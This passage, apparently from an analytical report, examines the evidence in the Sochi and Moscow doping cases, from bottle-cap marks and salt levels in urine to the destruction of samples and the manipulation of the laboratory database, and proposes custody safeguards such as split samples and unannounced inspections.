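If none of the 11 bottles had multiple T marks, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 24 per cent. At that rate, ordinary wear would produce multiple T marks on about 55 of the 232 suspect bottles, more than the 36 on which Champod's team found them. The results from those 11 bottles alone therefore could not rule out ordinary wear as the cause of the marks on all 36.

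Champod answered that the true number was 105 bottles, with 1,260 cap faces. He told the 2020 panel that no bottle his team had closed and left shut showed anything close to the marks of forced opening. If that covers all 105, the same formula gives an upper limit of 2.8 per cent, so normal wear could plausibly account for at most six or seven of the 232 bottles, not 36.

Counting the 1,260 faces as separate trials would lower the limit to 0.24 per cent, but that would be a mistake. The 12 faces of a cap share the same metal ring and closing, so they are likely to be marked or unmarked together.

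Even a sample of 105 bottles is too small to justify Champod's claim that multiple T marks are over 1,000 times more probable on a forced bottle than on an untouched one. If forcing always leaves such marks, the counts support a factor of at least about 36. To reach 1,000 from counts alone, he would have needed to examine almost 3,000 untouched bottles and find multiple T marks on none of them. He told CAS that, starting from even odds, his factor makes tampering more than 99.9 per cent probable. From the same odds, a factor of 36 makes it 97 per cent probable, which is still high, but the starting odds then matter more.

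The objection about sample size was the strongest of the five, but Champod largely overcame it in his reply. The 2020 panel found him more persuasive than Arnold. It accepted that he had now examined enough bottles, and noted that Arnold had criticised Champod's methods without offering a different interpretation of the images.

### Why the salt was enough against Zubkov

Zubkov's second sample from the Games contained 847 mmol/l of sodium, and two of his B bottles had multiple T marks. The Court of Arbitration for Sport set the marks aside as insufficient on their own and built its finding on the salt and the DNA:

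1. Both sides' experts agreed that no human body could produce that much sodium. The bottle therefore did not contain the urine as Zubkov had given it. He suggested no accident that could explain the salt, so somebody had added it deliberately.
2. The DNA was entirely Zubkov's. Either somebody had salted the original urine or somebody had replaced it with other urine of his.
3. Salting the original would hide no drug and would make the density disagree with the doping control form. Salting replacement urine would make the density agree. Somebody had therefore swapped the urine.
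4. A swap required a supply of Zubkov's clean urine, and the panel saw no plausible way to obtain it without his knowledge.
5. Zubkov was an experienced international athlete. He must have realised that a request for a substantial quantity of urine, outside normal testing and medical care, was meant to defeat the doping controls.
6. Nobody would go to the trouble of replacing clean urine with other clean urine from the same person. Zubkov had therefore used a prohibited substance.

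The panel confirmed that the athlete had used a prohibited method and a prohibited substance. It did not find him guilty of the separate offence of tampering, because the rules already treated urine substitution as a prohibited method and he had supplied the clean urine before the period the tampering rule covered.

The early steps are very strong because the athlete's own expert conceded the main fact. In the third step, the panel reasoned that nobody had any reason to salt the original urine, but someone who wanted to frame Zubkov would have had one. A density measurement can test for this. Adding enough salt to bring normal urine to 847 mmol/l would raise its density by 0.02 to 0.03, depending on the instrument, so a sample whose density still matched the form could hardly be the original urine with salt added.

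The fourth step is weaker than the panel thought. In Vilukhina's case, the IOC pointed to a Moscow laboratory inventory that listed urine she had given in October 2012. She said she had provided it at a hospital for a medical check-up. Rodchenkov replied that the hospital and the laboratory had no connection, and nobody explained how the sample came to be listed. If her account is true, urine given for an innocent purpose could end up in the laboratory. Zubkov did not claim that this had happened to him, and arbitrators can only go so far in supplying a defence that the athlete has not offered.

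The sixth step is also in tension with the IOC's own case. The IOC maintained that the laboratory automatically swapped the samples of everyone on the Duchess list, which means it would sometimes have replaced clean urine as a precaution. The swap therefore does not prove that this sample contained a drug, though it is good evidence that Zubkov meant to dope, since he had little other reason to supply urine for it.

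Rodchenkov testified that he remembered swapping Zubkov's urine on 5 and 23 February, but his diary for the 23rd did not mention it, and the panel gave his recollection limited weight. The panel treated Zubkov's place on the Duchess list as some additional support, but only after the salt evidence had established the swap.

### One opened bottle and no violation

In 2020, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decided the appeals of the biathletes Olga Zaytseva, Olga Vilukhina and Yana Romanova, who had won silver together in the relay. By then Champod had improved his evidence and the IOC had entries from the Moscow laboratory's database, but CAS still annulled Vilukhina's sanction.

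Marks on the bottle caps were the only relevant forensic evidence against her. The panel accepted that somebody had probably opened one of her three bottles, a conclusion the arbitrators in 2018 had been unwilling to draw from marks alone. But the panel was reluctant to infer from one marked cap that anyone had replaced the urine. It added that even a proven swap would not be enough without evidence that she knew of it and took part, for example by giving clean urine in advance.

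The other two bottles had no T marks, which the panel took as evidence against systematic swapping. Champod's weights support this. If the marked bottle favours forced opening by a factor of 1,000, and each of the other two favours the opposite by a factor of ten, the combined evidence favours all three having been forced open over none by a factor of only 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10, or ten. The evidence that somebody opened the bottle from 16 February is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the laboratory swapped all her samples.

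The rest of the evidence did not connect her to a swap. Rodchenkov had never seen her supply clean urine or take the steroid mixture. The Duchess list did not record whether anyone on it had taken the drugs, and some athletes the IOC sanctioned were not on it.

Irina Rodionova, the official who had allegedly received pictures of the doping control forms, said that her phone at the Games could not receive pictures. Two managers of a doping control station said that staff prohibited phones there and checked that athletes had fully closed their bottles. All three had an obvious interest in denying the scheme, but the IOC had only Rodchenkov's account to contradict them.

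Vilukhina got her sprint silver back. Romanova's appeal also succeeded, but the arbitrators did not annul Zaytseva's sanction, so the relay team remained disqualified. Burnier's 13 salt outliers had included one female biathlete, who cannot have been Vilukhina. If it was Zaytseva, her case would resemble Zubkov's, but the Vilukhina award does not give the reasons Zaytseva lost.

| Athlete | Did somebody open a bottle? | Did somebody replace the urine? | Did the athlete take part? |
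|---|---|---|---|
| Legkov (2018) | Not proved by the marks | Not proved | Not proved |
| Zubkov (2018) | Proved by the salt, not by the marks alone | Proved by the salt and his own DNA | Proved, because the swap needed his urine |
| Vilukhina (2020) | Likely for one bottle of three | Not proved | Not proved |

Zubkov lost because the evidence indicated that he had supplied the replacement urine. Without that link, even a perfect test for tampering would have shown only that somebody had interfered with the sample after he gave it. Using another man's urine would have made the swap even easier to prove, but it would have given the panel much less reason to conclude that Zubkov knew about it.

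### Collecting reference data before a dispute

Burnier's salt test used reference samples from the 2010 Vancouver Games. These dated from years before anyone alleged a swap at Sochi, so nobody could have chosen them to suit the IOC's case. Champod's evidence on the cap marks lacked this advantage. The athletes' expert objected that Burnier's reference group was too small, but the panel considered the comparison reliable.

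Champod had to create his reference data in 2017, when the IOC was already pursuing the athletes. That made reasonable technical decisions look suspicious. Arnold could argue that Champod chose loosely closed bottles to get the desired result. It took until 2020 for new experiments to persuade a panel otherwise.

An archive can avoid much of this by studying its seals when material first goes into storage. It could set aside unused containers from the same batch, close some of them normally, and put them through the same transport and freezing as the real items. Examiners should agree beforehand on how to classify doubtful marks, then examine a mix of suspect and untouched containers without knowing which is which.

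The number of controls limits what such a test can prove. If about 100 untouched containers produce no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 3 per cent. With about 300, it falls to 1 per cent. At 8 to 12 hours per bottle, examining the smaller set would take between 800 and 1,200 hours. That is a lot of time for one case but reasonable for a system that relies on the same seal for years.

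A photograph of the inside of each cap, taken when the bottle was sealed, would be even better because an examiner could compare the cap with its original condition. Photographing every bottle in detail would cost far too much in sport, but an archive with a few important items could afford it.

### Who should bear the loss

If the custodian has poured away urine, no later test can show what was in it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport placed the burden of this uncertainty on the IOC as the accuser. It added in 2020 that Vilukhina had no duty to manage the laboratory's database or guarantee its procedures, and could not be liable for the laboratories' failings.

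That is fair to an individual athlete, but it rewards a custodian who tampers skilfully. Two athletes who did the same thing could receive opposite verdicts because only one athlete's stored urine needed salt. The competitors who finished behind them are also harmed, although they had no more control over the laboratory than Vilukhina did.

Requiring accused athletes to disprove tampering would be worse, because an innocent athlete can hardly prove that they never gave anyone a bottle of urine, and a hostile custodian could ruin an athlete's career by scratching the inside of a bottle cap.

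It makes more sense to place the loss on whoever chose the custodian, controlled it or stood to gain from its dishonesty. The Russian Ministry of Sport financed the Sochi laboratory, WADA authorised it to test at the Games, and the IOC accepted the host's guarantee. The IOC's suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee in December 2017 followed this principle in part, because it penalised an institution for the system without requiring proof against each athlete. But it also burdened Russian athletes who had not competed at Sochi, and it did not address the IOC's and WADA's share of the responsibility.

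Sports bodies could also cancel a result when somebody has probably opened the sample, without banning the athlete or finding them at fault. Under such a rule, Vilukhina might have lost her sprint medal only if the marked bottle had come from that race. This would protect rivals better than the present system does, but a dishonest custodian could erase any result by damaging a seal. The rule would be safe only if no single party, including the host country, could reach the bottles alone.

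## How custodians destroyed samples and altered records in Moscow

At Sochi, the conspirators opened sealed bottles because foreign analysts were going to test the contents. In Moscow, Rodchenkov's staff ran the tests, entered the results and threw the urine away when the storage period ended, so they could protect most athletes with just a false database entry.

### Reporting positive samples as negative

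McLaren found that the false reporting ran from late 2011 to August 2015. When the first screen of an A sample pointed to a banned drug, the laboratory alerted Velikodny at the Centre of Sports Preparation. RUSADA supplied the athlete's name, and the deputy minister, Nagornykh, then ordered the laboratory to "save" or "quarantine" the sample. Quarantined samples went on to the usual confirmatory analysis. For a "save" order, the analysts stopped work, reported a negative result to WADA's central database and changed the LIMS to match, according to *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in a later dispute over the laboratory's data.

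Emails from 29 October 2013 show how the routine worked. Rodchenkov forwarded a batch of suspicious results, and Velikodny replied the same day with a list of 11 samples to save and four to quarantine. Three of the four quarantined samples belonged to athletes from France, Croatia and Azerbaijan. One of the saved samples belonged to a Paralympic skier whose name Velikodny did not know, so protection was not limited to star athletes.

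By December 2016 McLaren had records of more than 1,000 positive screens and more than 800 instructions from the ministry. The laboratory reported over 500 of the positive screens as negative, or about 130 a year. Mutko cited 160 to 200 violations a year in Russia's defence, so the laboratory hid at least two suspicious results for every three violations Russia reported. Some of the hidden results may have been false alarms, because the order to save a sample also prevented the analysis that would have confirmed or cleared it.

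The false reports left the doped urine in the freezer, so the method was safe only if nobody requested the bottles during the 90 days before the laboratory destroyed them. WADA's request for 67 stored samples in 2012 showed the risk. After Sochi, the laboratory therefore used the bottle-opening technique in Moscow too, to protect its most prominent athletes. Rodchenkov told McLaren that the FSB team came about once a month and that the laboratory swapped 5 to 20 samples a month on average. The FSB did not usually open the bottles of less prominent athletes, and the laboratory waited out the 90 days.

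### Falsifying the steroid profiles

WADA required steroid profiles from January 2014, which made lying harder because a false profile had to resemble the athlete's earlier ones. For one prominent woman in athletics, the laboratory gave WADA a normal ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, 1.3. In 2016 McLaren's scientific adviser, Christiane Ayotte, asked the laboratory's new director for the figure in its internal database (LIMS), which was 6.7. The laboratory had kept the true value, perhaps because it needed accurate profiles to choose matching urine for a swap.

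Eight weightlifters at the Russian championships in August 2014 had profiles more extreme than any Ayotte had seen. A message to Velikodny called the lifters "testosterone lovers" and warned that if the laboratory entered only the testosterone ratio, WADA's system would automatically alert RUSADA. The laboratory wanted figures from when the athletes had been clean. In the end, it reported eight negative results and left the profiles blank.

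The automatic alert stopped the laboratory from entering the true figures, but the laboratory avoided triggering it by leaving the field empty. WADA could have closed this gap by treating a missing profile as suspicious in itself, especially when eight were missing from one competition.

The laboratory also misreported which tests it had run. Auditors who visited in June 2015 found that it had reported a full set of tests for the blood-boosting drug EPO and related drugs on five blood samples, but had tested for only one of these drugs. WADA's independent commission reports that a laboratory in Cologne then ran the full set and found nothing. No athlete had escaped detection, but auditors would have missed the false record if they had looked only at the results.

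### December 2014, day by day

On 9 December 2014, less than a week after the documentary, WADA wrote to Rodchenkov and told him to keep "all A and B samples currently stored" in Moscow frozen until further notice, including everything collected since 10 September. The instruction covered samples from the previous 90 days, which the laboratory had to keep anyway, as well as older ones that it could normally have destroyed.

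Rodchenkov replied on Wednesday that the samples were safe, "the whole collection".

On Thursday the Ministry of Sport told him by phone that WADA was coming. WADA's letter had not mentioned a visit, but its auditors needed visas, each of which required an official letter of invitation. The ministry learned of the visit from the visa applications, six days before the auditors arrived.

Rodchenkov listed 37 stored samples that he knew were positive but had reported as negative. He thought he could defend six of them because the drug levels were arguably too low to report. Ten belonged to prominent boxers, and since he could not swap their urine, he handed the samples to RUSADA. The laboratory prepared a second list of 21 samples, which matches the number left over. It specified which stored urine to use for each sample and how much salt or water to add.

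On Friday 12 December the FSB team opened the bottles, and the laboratory replaced the urine. The contents later matched the second list in ways that would be hard to fake afterwards. For one male athlete, the list included an instruction to dilute the stored urine with water. McLaren's experts found very little salt in that sample, and its DNA did not match another sample in the athlete's name. Low salt alone proves little, but it is much more persuasive combined with the mismatched DNA and the written instruction to add water. The entry for a female wrestler listed two stored samples, and her bottle contained DNA from both the wrestler and another woman.

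The two lists also raise a doubt about the cap evidence. McLaren's examiner found tool marks on 25 of the 26 bottles he examined from the list of 37, but only 21 samples were on the list for swapping, so at least four marked bottles were not on it. The FSB may have opened those bottles as well, either at the same time or on an earlier visit. The examiner may also have seen tool marks in caps that nobody had forced, which would fit the later finding in Lausanne that his threshold was low.

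On Saturday 13 December, Rodchenkov had 1,417 samples destroyed. According to McLaren, all of them were more than 90 days old. WADA's commission says the destruction happened on a Saturday, three days before the visit, but that Saturday was four days before it.

The auditors arrived on Wednesday 17 December and learned that the store held about 3,000 samples and had room for 8,000 to 10,000. Rodchenkov had destroyed roughly a third of the samples held there the week before. He told the auditors that he had decided to "do some clean up" for their visit.

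Rodchenkov later argued that WADA's letter was ambiguous and that he had understood it to cover only samples collected since 10 September. McLaren read it the same way, but the letter covers everything in storage and mentions the recent samples only as part of that. Rodchenkov abandoned his explanation in interviews in March and June 2015, when he admitted that he had destroyed the samples to limit the audit and what another laboratory might find.

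Because of the 90-day rule, anyone who did not know about WADA's letter would have seen throwing out old urine on a Saturday as normal laboratory practice. The letter removed the legal excuse for destroying the samples, but it left them with him, the person who had the most reason to destroy them.

### The samples that remained

Sources disagree about how many samples WADA took. McLaren counted 3,571 over three visits, the first in December 2014. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *Has Russia scored an own goal?* (2020), which describes WADA's later investigation of the database, gives 4,144 for 17 December alone. WADA's auditors cannot have removed that many in one day if the store held about 3,000.

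The higher figure may include later collections or material that McLaren did not count. It is unlikely to be a count of bottles, because two bottles for each of 3,571 samples would make about 7,100. McLaren's total fits the auditors' account better, so WADA probably removed the 3,500 or more samples over three visits rather than all on 17 December.

WADA also left some samples behind in Moscow. In 2016 McLaren identified more than 300 that he wanted to examine, about 58 of them from prominent athletes. The Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation had sealed the storage area and would not release them. In November 2017 the sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, and the president of the Russian Olympic Committee told WADA that the samples were potential evidence in a criminal case and that Russian law prevented their release.

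The criminal investigation was a legitimate reason to hold the bottles and may have saved them from routine disposal, but the committee holding them belonged to the same state whose security service McLaren had accused of opening bottles. Russia sent WADA 2,262 samples in April 2019. A clean result could show only what a bottle contained in 2019, unless other evidence established that nobody had opened it in the meantime.

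### The samples destroyed in Lausanne

The Lausanne laboratory destroyed most of the 67 samples that Moscow sent it in 2012, ten of which still had doped urine in their B bottles if Rodchenkov's account is right. The samples should have been much safer there than in Moscow, because the laboratory was in another country and had a good reputation.

WADA's independent commission found that the laboratory had destroyed samples it had been specifically instructed to keep. The director, Martial Saugy, told the commission that storage space was a constant problem and that staff destroyed samples unless somebody asked for long-term storage. He accepted responsibility and changed the laboratory's procedures. The commission did not believe the destruction was merely an administrative mistake, but it found no evidence of other culpable conduct.

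After the commission's report came out, the laboratory denied that there had been any such instruction. In a statement quoted by the Sports Integrity Initiative, it said that 55 of the samples had been suitable for analysis and that it had sent WADA the results in November 2012. It also said that it had told WADA in writing in March 2013 that it had destroyed those 55, and that WADA did not object. This account is hard to reconcile with Saugy's earlier acceptance of responsibility. But if the written notice exists, WADA also missed a chance to discover the loss nearly two years before the documentary.

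The number of destroyed samples is probably 55, not 67. The commission and McLaren both reported that all 67 were destroyed. But the commission also wrote that after the ARD broadcast in December 2014, the laboratory asked WADA what to do with 12 low-volume samples it still had in storage. Those 12 and the 55 in the laboratory's statement add up to 67.

According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Saugy had attended the Sochi laboratory during the Games, purportedly as a representative of the Russian Ministry of Sport, and that he acknowledged that the Lausanne laboratory received payment for the work. Lausanne, the second custodian, therefore had a financial connection with a ministry whose laboratory it was supposed to check, though this does not show that anybody destroyed the samples to help Russia.

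WADA had other signs that something was wrong in Moscow. When Lausanne retested the 67 samples, the steroid profile of one suggested that the urine came from a different person than the urine Moscow had analysed. The Moscow laboratory said a technician had dropped the sample and replaced it with other urine to avoid punishment. On 11 January 2014, less than a month before the Games, Rodchenkov told WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, that he worked in a system that forced him to do things, but he would not say what they were.

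Moving the evidence to a second laboratory kept it out of Rodchenkov's reach, but that laboratory was short of freezer space and discarded the samples. WADA needed to have given an instruction to keep them that the laboratory could not later dispute, and it needed someone on staff who would notice a letter reporting that the samples were gone.

### Two copies of the same database

The laboratory's records were still in Moscow when Rodchenkov left Russia. McLaren asked for data from the laboratory's server in 2016 and did not get it. In October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA an extract from the laboratory information management system (LIMS) covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015.

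The extract contained many positive screens that the laboratory had never reported or followed up, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6834 Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024) also records. The extract supported McLaren's account of the false reporting but was weaker as evidence against individual athletes, who could argue that the whistleblower had altered it. WADA also needed the raw data from the laboratory's instruments to separate true positives from false alarms. It therefore made access to the original database a condition for readmitting RUSADA, which it had declared non-compliant with the anti-doping rules in 2015.

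In September 2018 WADA readmitted RUSADA without receiving the data, on condition that an authentic copy arrived by the end of the year. A WADA team went to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree terms of access, and Russia missed the deadline. Another team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019, including the LIMS and disks supplied by the Investigative Committee.

WADA now had two versions of the same records. Its investigators worked with digital forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne to compare them. The table shows what each kind of difference could mean.

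| Difference between the copies | Suspected change in Moscow | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A positive finding is only in the whistleblower's copy | Somebody deleted it | Somebody added it to the whistleblower's copy |
| A message has different wording in each copy | Somebody rewrote it | Somebody rewrote the whistleblower's version |
| A message dated before August 2015 is only in the Moscow copy | Somebody planted it later | The whistleblower's extract left it out |

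The comparison shows that the copies differ, but not which of them is false. To determine that, the investigators needed traces of the changes, and they reported finding many on the Moscow disks. According to WADA, someone had formatted disks, permanently erased files, and back-dated others, which makes new material look old. Database back-ups and selected entries from the logs of database commands were also missing.

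The missing back-ups are particularly hard to explain innocently. If the whistleblower had doctored the extract, old back-ups in Moscow would have proved it, so Russian officials would have had good reason to preserve them.

The timing also suggested that somebody in Russia had altered the data. WADA's compliance committee concluded that the changes had continued while WADA was copying it. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) dates the last change to 16 January 2019, the day before WADA's team finished. By then, Rodchenkov had been out of Russia for more than three years, and the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory's data.

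RUSADA denied that anybody had manipulated the data and argued that it was not responsible if somebody had. Unnamed Russian experts submitted reports to WADA challenging the forensic analysis, and the Ministry of Sport supplied further data in October 2019. WADA's investigators examined this material before the committee reached its conclusion.

### Messages planted to blame Rodchenkov

The LIMS included a message forum where laboratory staff discussed their work. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, WADA found that somebody had deleted 25 messages showing that Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the head of reception, took part in swapping samples and falsifying records just before WADA's visit in December 2014. Kudryavtsev later gave evidence for the athletes at CAS and called the Sochi scheme a figment of Rodchenkov's imagination. The deleted messages would have badly damaged his credibility.

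Somebody had also rewritten a harmless message from Kudryavtsev to Timofey Sobolevsky, Rodchenkov's assistant, that read "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the altered version, Sobolevsky writes to Rodchenkov and suggests letting Kudryavtsev in on their scheme. He says the two of them are making samples look positive and that athletes and trainers are paying them for it.

In a legal note on the case, WADA (2021) concluded that such messages were meant to support Russia's claim that Rodchenkov had run a private extortion racket. Kolobkov used them for that purpose in August 2019, when he wrote to WADA's president that Russian investigators had found messages between Rodchenkov and Sobolevsky about extorting athletes.

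The story was well chosen because part of it was true. WADA's independent commission had already found that Rodchenkov asked for money to conceal positive tests, and the runner Yuliya Stepanova said she had paid 30,000 roubles through an intermediary. The planted message also suggested that the positive results were fake. If people had believed it, lawyers for Russian athletes could have dismissed even the positive screens that remained in the whistleblower's copy as tools of blackmail.

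But Velikodny's emails, in which a ministry body told the laboratory which samples to save, are hard to explain if the scheme was a private racket. McLaren already had those emails, so nobody editing the database in Moscow could tamper with them.

### What the second copy made possible

WADA already had another set of the laboratory's results in its own central database. Nobody in Moscow could quietly rewrite those entries years later, but an entry could be false from the start, as the ratio of 1.3 was. The whistleblower's copy was more useful because it held what the laboratory had recorded for its own purposes.

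The copy also had to leave Moscow before the changes began. WADA obtained it by luck, nearly three years after collecting the bottles. If WADA's auditors had copied the LIMS in December 2014, it would have had a full database, taken by known people on a known date, instead of depending on an extract from a whistleblower.

The extract covered less than four years, and investigators still needed the raw data. Anything deleted in Moscow that was never in the extract may be lost for good. Investigators can use digital methods to detect a change to a file without a complete second copy, but they need a second copy to restore deleted data.

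It helped investigators that whoever edited the Moscow database could not be sure what WADA already had. If a copy of a deleted positive result existed elsewhere, the deletion could become further evidence of a cover-up, and many deletions did.

### The penalty for altering the data

On 9 December 2019 WADA's executive committee endorsed four years of sanctions against Russian sport. RUSADA disputed them, and the case went to CAS. On 17 December 2020 the panel found that RUSADA had failed to secure authentic data for WADA, according to the ruling reprinted by the Sports Integrity Initiative (2020). The panel called the changes to the data "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen", as quoted in Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'*. However, it cut the sanctions to two years, so they covered the next two Olympic Games but not the 2024 Games in Paris. Russian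 athletes could still compete as neutrals and make limited use of the national colours and the name Russia.

WADA had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the comfortable satisfaction required in the athletes' cases. It also did not have to prove that RUSADA itself had changed anything, because the rules made RUSADA responsible for delivering authentic data even if the Russian authorities were to blame.

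WADA did not need to prove that RUSADA was at fault, which seems harsh because RUSADA never controlled the database. But if proof of fault were required, a state could alter the evidence and leave its anti-doping agency to plead innocence. The rule gives every national agency a strong reason to make sure that someone independent holds its laboratory's data.

The ruling had less effect on the people who held the data. The panel ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic records, but RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over them, as Athletics Illustrated reported. In January 2021, RUSADA (2021) called the panel's findings on manipulation flawed and one-sided, but said it would not appeal, in the interest of Russian athletes.

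### Cases built on the recovered data

The database could support a case against an athlete even if the urine no longer existed. A charge based on a positive test depends on analysing the urine, but a charge of using a banned substance can rest on other evidence, including laboratory records.

On 13 April 2026 the Anti-Doping Division of CAS found that four Russian rowers had used banned drugs in 2014. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* announced the decision on 27 November 2026. The LIMS data and McLaren's reports showed that samples the rowers gave on 18 June and 18 July 2014 contained trenbolone, methenolone and oxandrolone, the three steroids in Rodchenkov's "Duchess" mixture. The 90-day storage period for these samples had expired before WADA wrote to Moscow in December 2014, so the laboratory could have destroyed the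 urine without breaking any rule.

The LIMS database listed the biathletes Vilukhina, Romanova and Zaytseva beside their Sochi sample numbers, which WADA took as a sign that the laboratory had picked those samples for swapping. In their 2020 appeals, the arbitrators held that being listed did not prove doping. Only Zaytseva lost, because one of her samples also contained an abnormal amount of salt. The rowers' records were much stronger evidence because they named the drugs.

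The International Testing Agency notified the four rowers on 13 April 2021, exactly five years before the CAS decision. CAS banned three of them for two years and three months, counted from the date of that notice, so the bans had ended in July 2023, before it ruled. The fourth, Sergej Fedorovtsev, received no ban. All four lost their results from the summer of 2014 to the end of 2015. The decision remains open to appeal.

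## Divided custody, outside observers and random checks

WADA recovered the Moscow results because a copy of the database existed outside the laboratory. At Sochi, no second set of urine samples was kept elsewhere, although outsiders were in the laboratory building throughout the Games.

### What the observers at Sochi saw

Sobolevsky, Krotov and colleagues (2014), who worked at the laboratory and included Rodchenkov, reported that it received 2,134 urine samples during the Olympics and that more than 50 Russian specialists and 25 foreign experts were there. The foreign experts included WADA's team of eight independent observers, who followed every part of the testing programme.

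McLaren found that the swaps began around midnight, after the foreign staff had left. However, according to WADA's *Report of the Independent Observers*, one of the observers was in the laboratory "across various times of the day and night". The observers praised the analysts and described a secure building whose only entrance was always guarded. WADA's president, Craig Reedie, called the programme "every bit as robust and professional" as WADA could have hoped (WADA, 2014).

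Rodchenkov's team could easily work around an observer who came and went. Visitors had to pass the guards, and the swap could wait until they left. An observer who stayed every night until the day shift arrived would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the laboratory would have had to analyse doped urine in the morning. But only one of the eight observers, Thierry Boghosian, was a laboratory specialist, and the group also had to cover the venues, the athletes' villages and the disciplinary hearings. The observers mainly checked whether the analysis met WADA's standard, and the swap took place in a room outside the area where analysts worked.

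The observers noticed some irregularities. The stickers carrying the sample codes could come off the forms, so somebody could have moved a code from one athlete to another. The IOC told officers to sign across the edge of each sticker, but not all of them did. In the laboratory, the observers also met a representative of the Russian Ministry of Sport whose role they could not establish. They reported this but apparently took the matter no further. The representative may have been Saugy, the Lausanne laboratory's director, but the Sports Integrity Initiative points out that WADA's staff knew him well, and a photograph from Sochi shows him beside a ministry representative.

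WADA's observers said that where they did not mention part of the programme, either it had gone well or they had been unable to observe it. The lack of complaints about the storeroom at night is therefore very weak evidence that nothing happened there.

### Cameras at the doors

Boghosian told the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) that his team had noted the laboratory's cameras, but that he could not recall checking any footage and did not know of another observer who had. The Sports Integrity Initiative, which reports his evidence, calls him the chief observer, though Andy Parkinson of UK Anti-Doping chaired the team.

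Two of Rodchenkov's former colleagues, Yury Chizhov and Grigory Krotov, testified that the cameras would have recorded any swapping. If so, footage could have cleared the laboratory, and the Sports Integrity Initiative finds it odd that the Russian authorities never produced any. The lack of footage is only modest evidence against the Russian account, because security systems often record over old footage within weeks and Rodchenkov did not make his allegations public until 27 months after the Games.

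If Rodchenkov's account is right, cameras at the doors would have missed the swap, because the bottles left the secure area through a hole in the wall. A camera outside the storeroom would have shown Kudryavtsev, the head of reception, doing his normal work, but not the bottles in his coat pocket.

A camera inside the storeroom would have been more useful. Reviewing the footage need not take long, because very little should move there after midnight. But the custodian must not control the recordings. Anyone who can delete files or switch off the camera can defeat the system, unless an outside body receives the footage live and investigates every gap.

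### Splitting the A and B bottles

One laboratory received both the A and B bottles at Sochi, so one team could replace the urine in both on the same night. If a custodian under a different authority had held the B bottles, Rodchenkov would have needed accomplices there too. Otherwise, the urine in the two bottles would have differed, as it did in the eight pairs that Moscow sent to Switzerland in 2012.

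Nobody discovered the mismatch, which shows the main limitation of splitting the bottles: somebody still has to compare them. Laboratories normally open the B bottle only after the A sample tests positive, and a successful swap makes the A sample negative. A split therefore also needs a rule requiring somebody to open some of the B bottles whose A samples tested negative.

The two custodians must also be independent. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of cooperating with a fraud. The chance that both cooperate is one in a hundred if they decide separately, but close to one in ten if they take orders from the same ministry.

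Splitting custody of the samples would not be very expensive. The IOC approved up to $5 million over ten years to store potentially 22,000 samples collected before the Tokyo Games, or about $227 each. At that price, storing one bottle from each of Sochi's 2,134 urine samples elsewhere for ten years would have cost about $485,000. Same-day transport would have cost extra.

Sending samples abroad is already routine. Sport Ireland (2025) ships its samples to an accredited laboratory in Germany. Olympic organisers need the first results quickly, so the A bottle may have to stay near the venue. The B bottle could go abroad, but it would have to leave on the day of collection, because Rodchenkov's team swapped urine on the night the bottles arrived. The Sochi samples went to Lausanne only after the Games, when the swapped urine was already in the bottles.

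The host could still interfere if it controlled the courier, and the foreign custodian might fail, as the Lausanne laboratory did when it discarded most of the 2012 samples. Splitting the bottles also does not protect against urine substituted before the athlete closes them.

### Two people at the storeroom

Kudryavtsev could enter the long-term store alone. If the door had had two locks, with the keys held by people who worked for different employers, he would have needed an accomplice. The organisers could probably have given the second key to one of the 25 foreign experts at the laboratory.

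The staff time a two-person rule requires depends on how much of the building it covers. A storeroom needs little because it can open at fixed times. Covering the reception area and the room where analysts open the A bottles would take a second person on every shift, day and night. The rule also fails if the second person works for the first, waits at the door without looking, or watches a door while someone passes the bottles through a hole in the wall.

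A recent criminal case shows why relying on a single custodian is risky in other fields too. In August 2026, a Sochi court sentenced Maksim Sobolevsky, head of the city's mortuary, to five years in a penal colony for substituting tissue samples, according to Kommersant's *Заведующий сочинским моргом получил пять лет колонии за подмену материалов* (2026). He is not the Timofey Sobolevsky who worked with Rodchenkov.

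### Measurements and samples the custodian does not know about

Rodchenkov's team knew the density they had to match, which, according to WADA's observers, officers had measured with a digital refractometer. A second measurement at the doping control station, such as electrical conductivity, would have made matching harder, because conductivity rises sharply with salt but hardly at all with urea. Someone who knew both figures could still try to match them by adding the right amounts of salt and urea, so extra measurements alone would not make a swap impossible.

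It would be safer for the officer to send the figures directly to an outside body and leave them off the form, so that the custodian never sees them. Better still, the officer could put a few millilitres of the urine in a third container, under a different code, and send it abroad. Another laboratory could then compare some of these portions with the bottles in the archive. This would require an extra tube for every athlete and an analysis for the few whose samples are checked. A dishonest officer at the station could defeat either measure by revealing the figures or filling the third container with something else. To be fair to athletes, the system would also have to give them access to the hidden results in any dispute.

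Planted samples also depend on the custodian not knowing which ones they are. At Sochi, the laboratory unknowingly tested several control samples and reported them correctly. This showed that the analysts were competent, but it could not reveal the swaps, because the conspirators replaced only samples whose codes they had received, and they had not received the codes of the control samples.

To test a custodian's honesty, a planted sample has to look like one that the custodian wants to change. An official could put urine containing a steroid in bottles that appeared to come from a protected athlete. If the laboratory reported no drug, there would be serious grounds to suspect it of dishonesty. An honest laboratory would report a positive, so to protect the athlete, someone outside the laboratory would need a sealed record showing that the sample was planted. The test would fail if the athlete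 or an official told the conspirators about it.

### Inspections without warning

If WADA had arrived unannounced in December 2014, the Moscow laboratory would have had no time to swap samples. At Sochi, an inspector who checked the stored bottles against a list while the FSB officer Blokhin had the B bottles would have found some missing, without needing a chemical test.

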